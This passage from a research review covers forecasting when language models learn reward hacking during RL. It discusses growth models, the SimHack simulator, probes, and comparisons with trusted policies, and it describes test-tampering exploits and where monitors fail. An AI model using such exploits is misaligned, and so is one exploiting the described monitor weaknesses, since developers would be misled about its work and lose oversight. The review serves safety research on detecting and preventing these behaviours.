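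When fitted to the same two common words, the equation predicts about 42 steps for "ocean", 52 for "copper" and 72 for "Tuesday". These predictions are much better than the constant-$r$ model's, though still too early for "Tuesday". But the two common words imply values of $\eta$ that differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas their values of $r$ matched. A forecaster might therefore use the constant-$r$ formula for hacks that start above about 1% and expect rarer ones to take much longer than the formula predicts.

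The lowest starting rates are also uncertain. All the published rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on about 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The constant-$r$ model fails even at the bottom of this range, because it predicts that a word starting at 0.004% would have reached 50% by step 45. The post also gives only one onset per word, so we can't tell how much the onset would vary if the company repeated the runs.

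Rarity can keep a hack from taking over a training run of fixed length. In Prime Intellect's data, the rarest word started at 0.16% and didn't quite reach 50% within the run. This supports a weaker claim than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. In the equation of Rad and colleagues, a hack with a probability of exactly zero never grows.

Little time is left once a hack becomes visible. In another of the company's experiments, the planted word "silver" went from almost never appearing to being in about half of outputs within roughly 20 steps. The constant-$r$ model also gives 20 steps for the rise from 1% to 50%. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaks within two steps of takeoff, but this gives no advance warning, because the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the hack rate $p$ is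 already 50%. Signals inside the model may appear earlier. Beigi and colleagues found one that leads the hack rate by about 40 steps (covered in the next section).

### Competition from honest work

The growth models so far ignore honest answers, which earn reward too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied how the two compete when an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the hack rate divided by the rate of correct answers. In simplified notation, their result for plain gradient training is

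$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(\ell + q\,b).$$

Here $p$ is the share of all outputs that the checker accepts, and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The number $b$ is never negative and measures how differently hacks and correct answers change the model during training. The term $\ell$, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. If $\ell$ is negative enough, learning the honest task makes hacks less common.

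In the equation, a rising $q$ speeds up growth, which raises $q$ further. All four quantities change as the model learns, so a forecaster can't simply measure $r$ early in a run and extrapolate.

Prime Intellect tested the effect of competition by changing how it scored the honest part of a task. The model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences", and using the word "silver" again earned the hidden reward.

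| How the rules are scored | Honest score during training | Steps until "silver" reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking took over fastest where honest effort couldn't raise the score, and slowest where the model could still improve at the task. The company also added a rule against the letter "v", which rules out writing "silver". The rule encouraged the hack, apparently because it also made a good honest score harder to reach. The table gives one figure per setting, so the differences of a few steps in the middle may be noise.

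Easy tasks sped up hacking in this experiment, but in coding they seem to slow it down. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that hacking took over in 60% of unmonitored runs on easier problems and 100% on harder ones, and that it started about 70 steps later on the easier problems. The difference probably comes from how the hack earns reward. "Silver" adds to the score of an output that already follows every rule, so when all outputs follow the rules, only the word can earn extra reward. A coding hack typically earns the same score as an honest solution, so its advantage shrinks as more of the other rollouts solve the problem. A forecaster should therefore check whether the exploit adds to honest reward or replaces it.

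### Shortcuts that accompany good answers

An exploit also spreads sooner if good answers tend to contain it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on scores from an AI judge, plus a bonus whenever an output contained a chosen feature. The four features were a particular word, a format, a blessing phrase and praise of the answer itself. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, and hacking emerged in six of the eight settings. They defined onset as the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contained the feature.

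The odds ratio in the following table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular word | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular word | 1.09 | 116 |
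| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

On both kinds of task, runs with a higher odds ratio tended to have an earlier onset. This is probably because training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it, much like positive leakage in Moya and colleagues' equation. Six runs of one model are too few to establish a rule, but a forecaster could measure the odds ratio with little compute and long before most of these onsets.

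By the end of training, the model had not hacked in two of the settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that it needed more steps to discover the features because they were so rare in those tasks. This is another reason to doubt that every rare hack takes over within a realistic run.

Onset also doesn't determine how fast a hack spreads. The format hack took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, while the other hacks spread rapidly. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the format in 66% of trials and the others in at least 95%. Asking a model for each feature before training might therefore help predict which hacks will spread slowly.

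### What earlier training leaves behind

The starting hack rate can also miss a tendency to hack that the model picked up earlier. *Countdown-Code* tests this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits both its solution and the file that checks it, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the check.

Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating. Hack rates were close to zero after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised them to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the final tests, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 85% of answers when it sampled tokens randomly and in 96% when it always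 chose the most probable next token.

With the same cheating examples, Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. All these models would have looked about equally safe if measured just before reinforcement learning. A forecaster who had trained only Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B would have badly underestimated hacking in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

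In a second experiment, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating examples. Hacking began latest at 5% in all three small models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only how fast the hack rate rose, and the rate ended near 80% in each case. The 5% set contained 100 cheating examples, fewer than the larger set in the first experiment had, so the share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number.

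Qwen2.5-7B's hack rate stayed near zero for the whole run when the cheating examples were removed before fine-tuning. A forecaster who searches the earlier training data for hacks can therefore learn something that sampling the model doesn't reveal.

### Simulating a run with SimHack

So many things affect onset that no formula based on one or two measurements is likely to predict it well. Deng and colleagues instead built SimHack to simulate a whole run step by step, using what it has learned from real runs of a smaller model. The forecaster specifies a training recipe, meaning the starting model, the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. SimHack then works as follows:

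1. Before training, the forecaster samples the target model many times on each prompt (1,024 times in the main experiments) and records the shares of three behaviors: correct, hacking and other.
2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random according to their current shares.
3. It scores each outcome against the others for the same prompt, using the GRPO comparison $a_r$.
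4. It updates the shares of the three behaviors on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.
5. It continues to the end of the run, then repeats the whole simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The update in step 4 works on log-ratios. For each prompt, SimHack starts from the logarithms of correct/other and hacking/other, and adds an offset $\Delta$ to each as training proceeds. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, each offset follows

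$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the recipe's learning rate. $A_t$ amplifies or shrinks the change so far, and $b_t$ adds a new change. SimHack calculates both from the scored outcomes in the batch, using learned numbers that describe how strongly each behavior on one prompt affects each behavior on another. A hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on a different problem.

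Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct outputs, 1% hacks and 79% other outputs. If the offsets reach 0.5 for correct outputs and 3 for hacks, the shares become 25%, 15% and 60%. If $A_t$ were always 0 and $b_t$ and the learning rate were constant, the hacking log-ratio would rise by the same amount at every step, much as it does in the simple growth model. SimHack in effect replaces the fixed $r$ with a value that depends on what the run has sampled.

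Deng and colleagues fitted the learned numbers to the ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which all used the same recipe. They recorded every step of these runs, chose the values that made the observed behaviors most probable, and then kept those values fixed.

### How accurate the simulated onsets were

The main test used eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten real runs of each. The tasks were programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests. For comparison, Deng and colleagues also predicted when hacking would begin from five real runs of the target recipe itself. They scored both predictions on the other five runs.

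| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the earliest fifth of onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which uses a lower learning rate. This is probably because none of its runs reached 50%, in which case the method records the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

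The simulator, though fitted to a smaller model, beat real runs of the target partly because onset varies greatly between runs of the same recipe, which makes the median of five runs a noisy estimate. The comparison also makes the real runs look worse than they are. Splitting ten runs into two halves always puts the halves' medians on opposite sides of the overall median, so the difference between them is, on average, twice their distance from it. Even the median of all ten runs would have had an error of about 12%, so SimHack did about as well as was possible on this test.

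The last row of the table matters most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over. It shows how well each method predicted the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, with a larger penalty for forecasts that are too late than for those that are too early. By this measure, SimHack was barely better than the five real runs, and on some recipes it was clearly worse.

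SimHack saves compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours. One run of the larger model took 49, so running each of the eight recipes five times on the larger model would take almost 2,000. The 133 hours don't include the sampling in step 1, which generated about a million outputs, about 17 times as many as an average training run in the dataset. But this sampling is needed only once for each starting model, and sampling takes less compute than training.

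### Changing the recipe to delay onset

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to compare curricula, the orders in which training presents problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation and tested them in real training runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary curricula, and the rate of honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This average doesn't show how the new orders compare with the best ordinary one. Still, the delay is large for a change that removes no problems and adds no monitoring.

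One of the ordinary curricula put easy problems first, as is common, and it reached the onset of hacking earlier than many of the alternatives. This order groups the hard problems late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with any hack the model finds. This fits the result of Wong and colleagues, who added easier problems to the training set instead of moving them to the front.

More rollouts per prompt also tended to bring onset forward. In ordinary mathematics training, by contrast, *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports the same average learning curve with 4 rollouts per prompt as with 16, apart from the noise. A rough calculation suggests why rare hacks differ. Suppose a group of $G$ rollouts contains one hack and everything else fails with the same score. The hack's advantage is then $\sqrt{G-1}$, which the update divides by $G$ when it averages over the group. A rare hack with probability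 $p$ appears in about $Gp$ of groups, so its average push is

$$Gp \cdot \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\,\sqrt{G-1}.$$

Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts doubles this push, from $3.9p$ to $7.9p$. Group size matters much less for a behavior that already appears several times in most groups.

### How much the starting hack rate reveals

Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher starting hack rate can take much longer to reach onset. In Prime Intellect's planted-keyword runs, by contrast, starting rates predicted onset fairly well. Those runs used the same model, prompt and training settings, and changed only the word. When Prime Intellect kept the word "silver" and changed only the scoring of the rules, onset ranged from step 38 to step 77. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that the starting rate matters when everything else is equal, but other differences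 can easily outweigh it.

An average starting rate also hides how hacks are spread across prompts. A policy that hacks in 1% of rollouts on every problem has the same average rate as one that hacks in every rollout on 1% of problems and never on the rest. With the first policy, a hack will often be the only success in its group, and training will reinforce it. With the second, every rollout in an affected group gets the same score, so the hack gets no advantage. SimHack can distinguish the two policies because it tracks each prompt separately.

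Prediction also depends on which kind of hack is measured. Deng and colleagues also studied a loophole that let programs pass by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. At the start of training, most programs that passed this way were ordinary failed attempts. Obvious hard-coding of the answers was much rarer, but it came to dominate training. A detector that counted both as hacks would have given a high starting rate with little bearing on the behavior that later spread.

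### Where the simulation stops working

SimHack's forecasts apply only to the loopholes and prompts in its reference runs. Its learned parameters describe how particular problems affect one another, so they can't be used to forecast a new problem. Deng and colleagues also fitted the simulator separately for each of their two loopholes. A developer who adds new training tasks would have to collect new reference runs.

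The forecaster also needs access to the target model to measure its starting rates, so SimHack can forecast what training will do to an existing model, but not how one that hasn't been built yet will behave. The extrapolation in size was modest, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were short programs with no written reasoning. Agents that work for hours and can find several different exploits may not fit into three categories of behavior.

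Hacks that never appear in the starting samples are the hardest to predict. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, SimHack replaces a rate of zero with an arbitrary small positive number. If 1,024 rollouts on a prompt contain no hacks, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. In the simple growth model with $r = 0.23$, a starting rate of one in 10,000 leads to onset after about 40 steps and one in a billion after about 90, while a rate of exactly zero never leads to onset. The choice of number may matter little when the model already hacks on other prompts, because SimHack lets hacking spread between prompts. But if an exploit has not appeared on any prompt, for example because the model can't yet carry it out, the predicted onset depends heavily on the arbitrary starting rate.

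## Testing whether a model understands an exploit before it uses it

A simulation of training reveals little about future hacking if the starting model never hacks. But a model that doesn't hack yet may already be able to explain how a hack would work, and a developer can ask it to. Beigi and colleagues asked the model throughout training, so the weaker system in their test is an earlier checkpoint of the same run.

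Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was trained on competitive programming problems, with a proxy reward equal to the share of tests passed in an incomplete test set. A program could also defeat the tests by using an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, ending the test program early, or altering the test report. The model saw only the problem statements, so it had to discover the flaws during training.

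### Three abilities and three ways to measure them

Beigi and colleagues tracked whether the model could judge if a solution was correct ("correctness self-assessment"), predict whether the flawed tests would accept it ("proxy recognition"), and explain how the solution could pass those tests while failing the task ("exploit reasoning").

The simplest way to measure these abilities is to read the reasoning the model writes before each solution. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored this reasoning from 0 to 5 for each ability. But a model may understand an exploit without writing about it.

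Beigi and colleagues therefore also asked the model directly. At every checkpoint, they showed it the same problems and finished solutions and asked one question for each ability, without revealing any test results. The same two judges scored the answers. Since the problems and solutions never changed, any change in the scores had to come from the model. Almost a third of the exploit understanding these questions revealed was missing from the model's written reasoning.

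The third method doesn't depend on what the model writes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen so that the sum is high when some property is present and low when it is absent. To build one for exploit reasoning, Beigi and colleagues averaged the activations for questions where the model's answer later scored 4 or 5, and subtracted the average for those where it scored 0 or 1:

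$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}, \qquad s = \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|}.$$

Here $h$ is a new list of activations and $s$ is its score. If there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for high-scoring answers and (1, 2) for low-scoring ones, $v$ would be (2, −1). The high average would score 2.2 and the low average 0, so a new question with a score of 1.8 would be much closer to the high average. The probe reads the activations just before the model starts to answer.

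The three probes had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.90 on examples not used to build them. The AUCs were still above 0.8 for types of exploit that the researchers left out when building the probes. This suggests that a probe can recognize some unfamiliar exploits, although all three types attack the same test program.

### The scores rise before hacking spreads

| Event | Step, from direct questions | Step, from activations |
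|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment passes its threshold | 27 | 22 |
| Proxy recognition passes its threshold | 47 | 43 |
| Exploit reasoning passes its threshold | 103 | 96 |

Beigi and colleagues define the start of sustained hacking as the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 25%, which occurred near step 164. They also combined the answers to the direct questions into one score, the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model got at least 4 for all three abilities. This score reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

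The 40-step lead alone is weak evidence, because both the score and the hack rate rise during training. With a suitable threshold, anything that rises steadily, even the number of steps completed, could appear to lead hacking. A forecaster needs to know whether the score improves predictions based on the current hack rate, which is easy to measure. Beigi and colleagues tested this by grouping 200 checkpoints from before hacking began and recording the hack rate 20 steps later.

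| Current hack rate | Later hack rate, low score | Later hack rate, middle score | Later hack rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score went on to hack more than checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. The score therefore contains information about later hacking that the current hack rate doesn't. Some of the difference may come from training time, because among checkpoints that rarely hack, those with high scores are probably from later in training. Comparing checkpoints from the same step of different runs would rule this out.

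The score also doesn't show that the model understands an exploit before it first uses it. In one example from the paper, the model was already submitting a hack at step 40 and reasoning that the solution was correct. By step 140, it was submitting the same hack while stating that it didn't solve the problem. The step 40 hack resembles the apparently accidental early hacks that EleutherAI found. The score seems to precede the spread of hacking rather than the first hack.

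"Correctness self-assessment" is also somewhat misleading, because the judges scored how clearly the model assessed a solution, not whether the assessment was right. At step 40, after this ability had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions, and this fell to 14% by step 200. The combined score has less of this problem because a high mark for exploit reasoning requires the model to explain how a solution could pass the tests and still be wrong.

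### Results for other models

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with models of other sizes and from other families.

| Model | Combined score at the end of training | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion (instruction-tuned) | 0.82 | 48% |

The experiment also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the paper's text gives no results for it. The smallest model would have been a poor predictor of the larger ones' behavior, since it developed neither the understanding nor the hacking. The change from 7 to 14 billion parameters is harder to interpret because the 7-billion figures appear to be for a model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). The instruction-tuned version scored 0.74, close to the 14-billion model's score.

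Llama had the highest score but hacked less than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the three factors in a hack rate, the questions come closest to measuring part of $p_{\text{can}}$, because they test whether a model can explain an exploit it has been shown. They don't test whether it would think of the exploit on its own, and they provide little information about $p_{\text{choose}}$. A score threshold that works for one model family may therefore give the wrong onset of hacking for another.

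### Understanding remains after hacking stops

Near step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. They rewarded one copy for true success. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but its combined score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, the hack rate took only 22 steps to reach 25% again, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

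The high score isn't surprising, because rewarding correct programs doesn't train a model to forget how to fool a bad test. The fast return of hacking may not depend on this understanding. The copy was still hacking in 3% of rollouts, so training could reinforce hacks immediately, without the long search at the start. Going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps requires the log-odds to grow by only about 0.11 per step, half the rate in Prime Intellect's runs with common keywords.

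A model's low hack rate under a sound reward is poor evidence of how it will behave under a flawed one. The model can also switch between exploits. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits, the third accounted for 85–91% of hacks after 60 steps. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more often, a much shorter warning than in the original run.

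Asking a model about its own behavior may be less reliable than asking it about fixed solutions. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues questioned a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack even though its prompt forbade hacking. The model still identified the exploits as hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

### How many warnings would be false?

The most important missing result is how often the score rises in runs where hacking never takes over. The 200 checkpoints don't show this, because they all came from runs where hacking later took over. The smallest Qwen model is one reassuring case, since it hardly hacked and its score never approached 0.35, but a model that small may just be bad at explaining code.

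The score can give false warnings. On the original runs, sustained hacking began about 20 steps after the score reached about 0.55. The copy rewarded for true success stayed above 0.7 for 80 steps, but its hack rate stayed low. The forecast therefore holds only if the reward remains exploitable, and developers often don't know whether it does.

The length of the lead also depends on the threshold. Beigi and colleagues chose 0.35 to describe runs they had already seen, though they report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

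| Combined score | Approximate steps until sustained hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 40 |
| 0.15 | More than 60 |

A developer who wants more warning could lower the threshold, but an honest model also scores roughly 0.15, so a threshold set there would trigger an alarm in almost every run. Developers would need runs in which hacking never takes over to determine how far above 0.15 the threshold has to be.

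One result suggests that the score reflects more than how long a model has trained. When Beigi and colleagues gave a copy of the model random rewards, its score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps instead of continuing to rise.

The slightly longer lead from activations isn't a real forecast, because Beigi and colleagues built the probes from the model at step 200, after hacking had taken over, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A forecaster at step 96 wouldn't have had those probes. Probes from an earlier run might work, but this would need to be tested separately.

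Like hints, the direct questions work only for exploits someone has already thought of. They also suggest to the model that something may be wrong with the solution.

Nobody seems to have replicated the forecast yet. A replication should be feasible because Golechha and colleagues have released coding environments with the same three exploits. To be useful, it would need to include many runs with a sound reward from the start. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues plan to release for simulating onset would help less, because they record what the models did, and putting new questions to the models requires the saved models themselves.

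### Other warnings from a model's activations

A probe can be built from a model that hasn't started hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang used 60 pairs of everyday sentences to build a probe for shortcut-taking, using a model that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. They then trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on coding problems whose tests the models could rewrite. The probe's score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, and it stayed flat in control runs where the models couldn't change the tests. Beigi and colleagues' forecast lacks this kind of control. But the score from Wu and Tang's probe rose together with hacking, not clearly before it.

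In the same experiment, early checkpoints from about step 10 to step 25 would have misled a forecaster. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own programs usually failed the rewritten tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, when they returned to hacking with a version that worked.

The best measurements of false alarms come from work on a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly elsewhere. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in the activations, including honesty and power-seeking, while training four models on example answers. On new datasets, their monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.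 All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous.

However, the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the change in behavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is therefore mainly a low-effort way to decide which checkpoints need a full test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason for caution. They trained a model on bad and good financial advice in turn, and found that a sudden rotation in its trained weights, which earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with bad behavior.

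Warnings can also appear within a single rollout. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a probe from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of hacking. They gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest program could pass. In runs where the model cheated, the probe's "going badly" score began to diverge from its score in other runs about five turns before the first hack.

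| Study | Lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | About 40 training steps | Not measured |
| Wu and Tang | No clear lead | Score stays flat in runs without the loophole |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Median of 0 training steps | 2.0% of safe checkpoints |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | About 5 turns within a rollout | 73% of non-cheating runs reach the level at which others cheat |

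The last figure rules out an alarm with a fixed threshold. The rise in the score within a run works better, with an AUC of 0.77, but is still far from reliable. The pattern also varies by model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score was high in both cheating runs and honest failures, so it didn't distinguish them. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found similar variation with probes for hacking itself. The signal was strongest early in the response for a Llama model and towards the end for a Qwen model.

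A probe may not be worth using for obvious hacks. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model that learned to copy a value from its prompt. A probe detected the copying almost perfectly, but so did a simple check of the output.

Moving a probe from a weaker model to a stronger one is even riskier. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a monitor on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and when they applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. A simpler version missed about a third of them. Refitting the monitor on the larger model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16%, but a forecaster can do that only after the larger model exists and some of its runs have gone wrong.

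## Comparing a new policy with a trusted weaker one

When nobody can name an exploit in advance, a developer can still use anomaly detection, which looks for behavior that doesn't fit a normal pattern. The developer compares the stronger policy's actions with those of a weaker policy that people have checked and found acceptable, using the same situations for both, and flags the stronger policy if the two differ greatly. Since the stronger policy must already exist in some form, the comparison mainly helps predict how it will behave later in training or in deployment.

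### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan and colleagues proposed this approach in 2022 because the phase transitions they had observed came with little warning. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has four tasks in traffic control and one in COVID response. For each task, they trained policies of different sizes on a flawed proxy reward. One of the researchers then labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies. They excluded the ambiguous policies, which left 10 to 23 per task and probably made the test easier than real use would be.

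The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network, since small networks had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. For the task where larger policies stop cars on the on-ramp, it had only four internal units. The detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy for 5 rollouts of 270 steps in traffic, or 32 rollouts of 200 steps in the COVID simulation.
2. At every tenth step in traffic and every step in COVID, record the probabilities $P$ that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions, and the probabilities $Q$ that the trusted policy gives to them in the same situation.
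3. Calculate the distance between $P$ and $Q$.
4. Combine the distances into one score for the policy, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

One of the two distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each policy with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

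Suppose the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2, while the trusted policy does the reverse. Then $M$ is (0.5, 0.5), and each KL term is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$, so their average, the divergence, is also about 0.19 nats. The divergence is 0 for identical policies and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The other distance, Hellinger, is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$, which is 0.2 here and at most 1.

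Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, also called AUC. Here, it is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the problematic policy a higher score than the acceptable one, and random guessing would get 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
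| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, average speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which detector to trust. Even the high scores come from very few policies. The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies, so a score of 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly.

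Pan and colleagues also reported each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. On the first task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same as flagging all ten policies without examining them.

The mean and the range can rank policies differently because a policy may hack at only a few moments. Suppose one COVID policy differs from the trusted policy by 0.6 on five critical days and by 0.01 on the other 195. Its mean distance is 0.025, half that of a harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day, but the harmless policy has a range of zero. This may explain why the range did so much better on the COVID task.

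### Honest improvement also looks unusual

A stronger policy should act differently from a weaker one, or there would be little reason to train it. In the following invented example, the distance between the two policies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions over the three types of outcome on a set of coding tasks.

| Policy | Honest solutions | Failures | Hacks | Distance from trusted policy |
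|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0 |
| Stronger and honest | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.13 |
| Stronger and hacking | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |

The honest policy is more than three times as far from the trusted policy as the hacking policy is, so any threshold low enough to flag the hacking policy also flags the honest one. If the new and trusted policies use an exploit equally often, it adds nothing to the distance between them, so the comparison would miss it.

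Taking the proxy reward into account doesn't always help. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four simple grid games: a safe one, an honest one trained on the true reward, and a hacking one trained on the proxy. It scored each policy by its proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times its distance from the safe policy, and checked whether any positive $\lambda$ ranked the honest policy first. In many cases, no positive $\lambda$ did.

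Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the honest one earns 14 at a distance of 1, and the hacking one earns 30 at a distance of 2. The honest policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is below 4 and the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 16, so no $\lambda$ selects it. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 6, any $\lambda$ between 3.2 and 4 would work. The method therefore works only if hacks are much farther from the safe policy than honest improvements are.

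Moya and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. The monitor in their proof has access to everything that training produces, including the outputs, the automatic checker's verdicts, the model's parameters and the gradients. In one case, every output that the checker accepts is correct, and in another, some are hacks. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same record, apart from random variation. A monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of runs with hacks must therefore also raise one in 90% of the matching runs without hacks.

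To do better, a monitor needs other information about which outputs are correct, such as human audits of some accepted outputs. A trusted policy provides some of this information, but only about the kinds of output it produces. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every pattern of checker errors, but a detector may still work well on the hacks that developers usually encounter, because these often share recognizable features.

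### Choosing what to compare

Comparing actions one step at a time can miss a hack. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) showed this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so a policy could save money by giving slightly less at each step. Its actions stayed close to the trusted policy's while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every five minutes the trusted policy gives a dose with probability 50% and the new one with 45%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at each step is only about 0.001 nats, but the patient receives about 14 fewer doses a day.

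Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. This is the same as comparing actions when a chatbot answers a single prompt, but the two comparisons can give very different results when an agent takes many steps.

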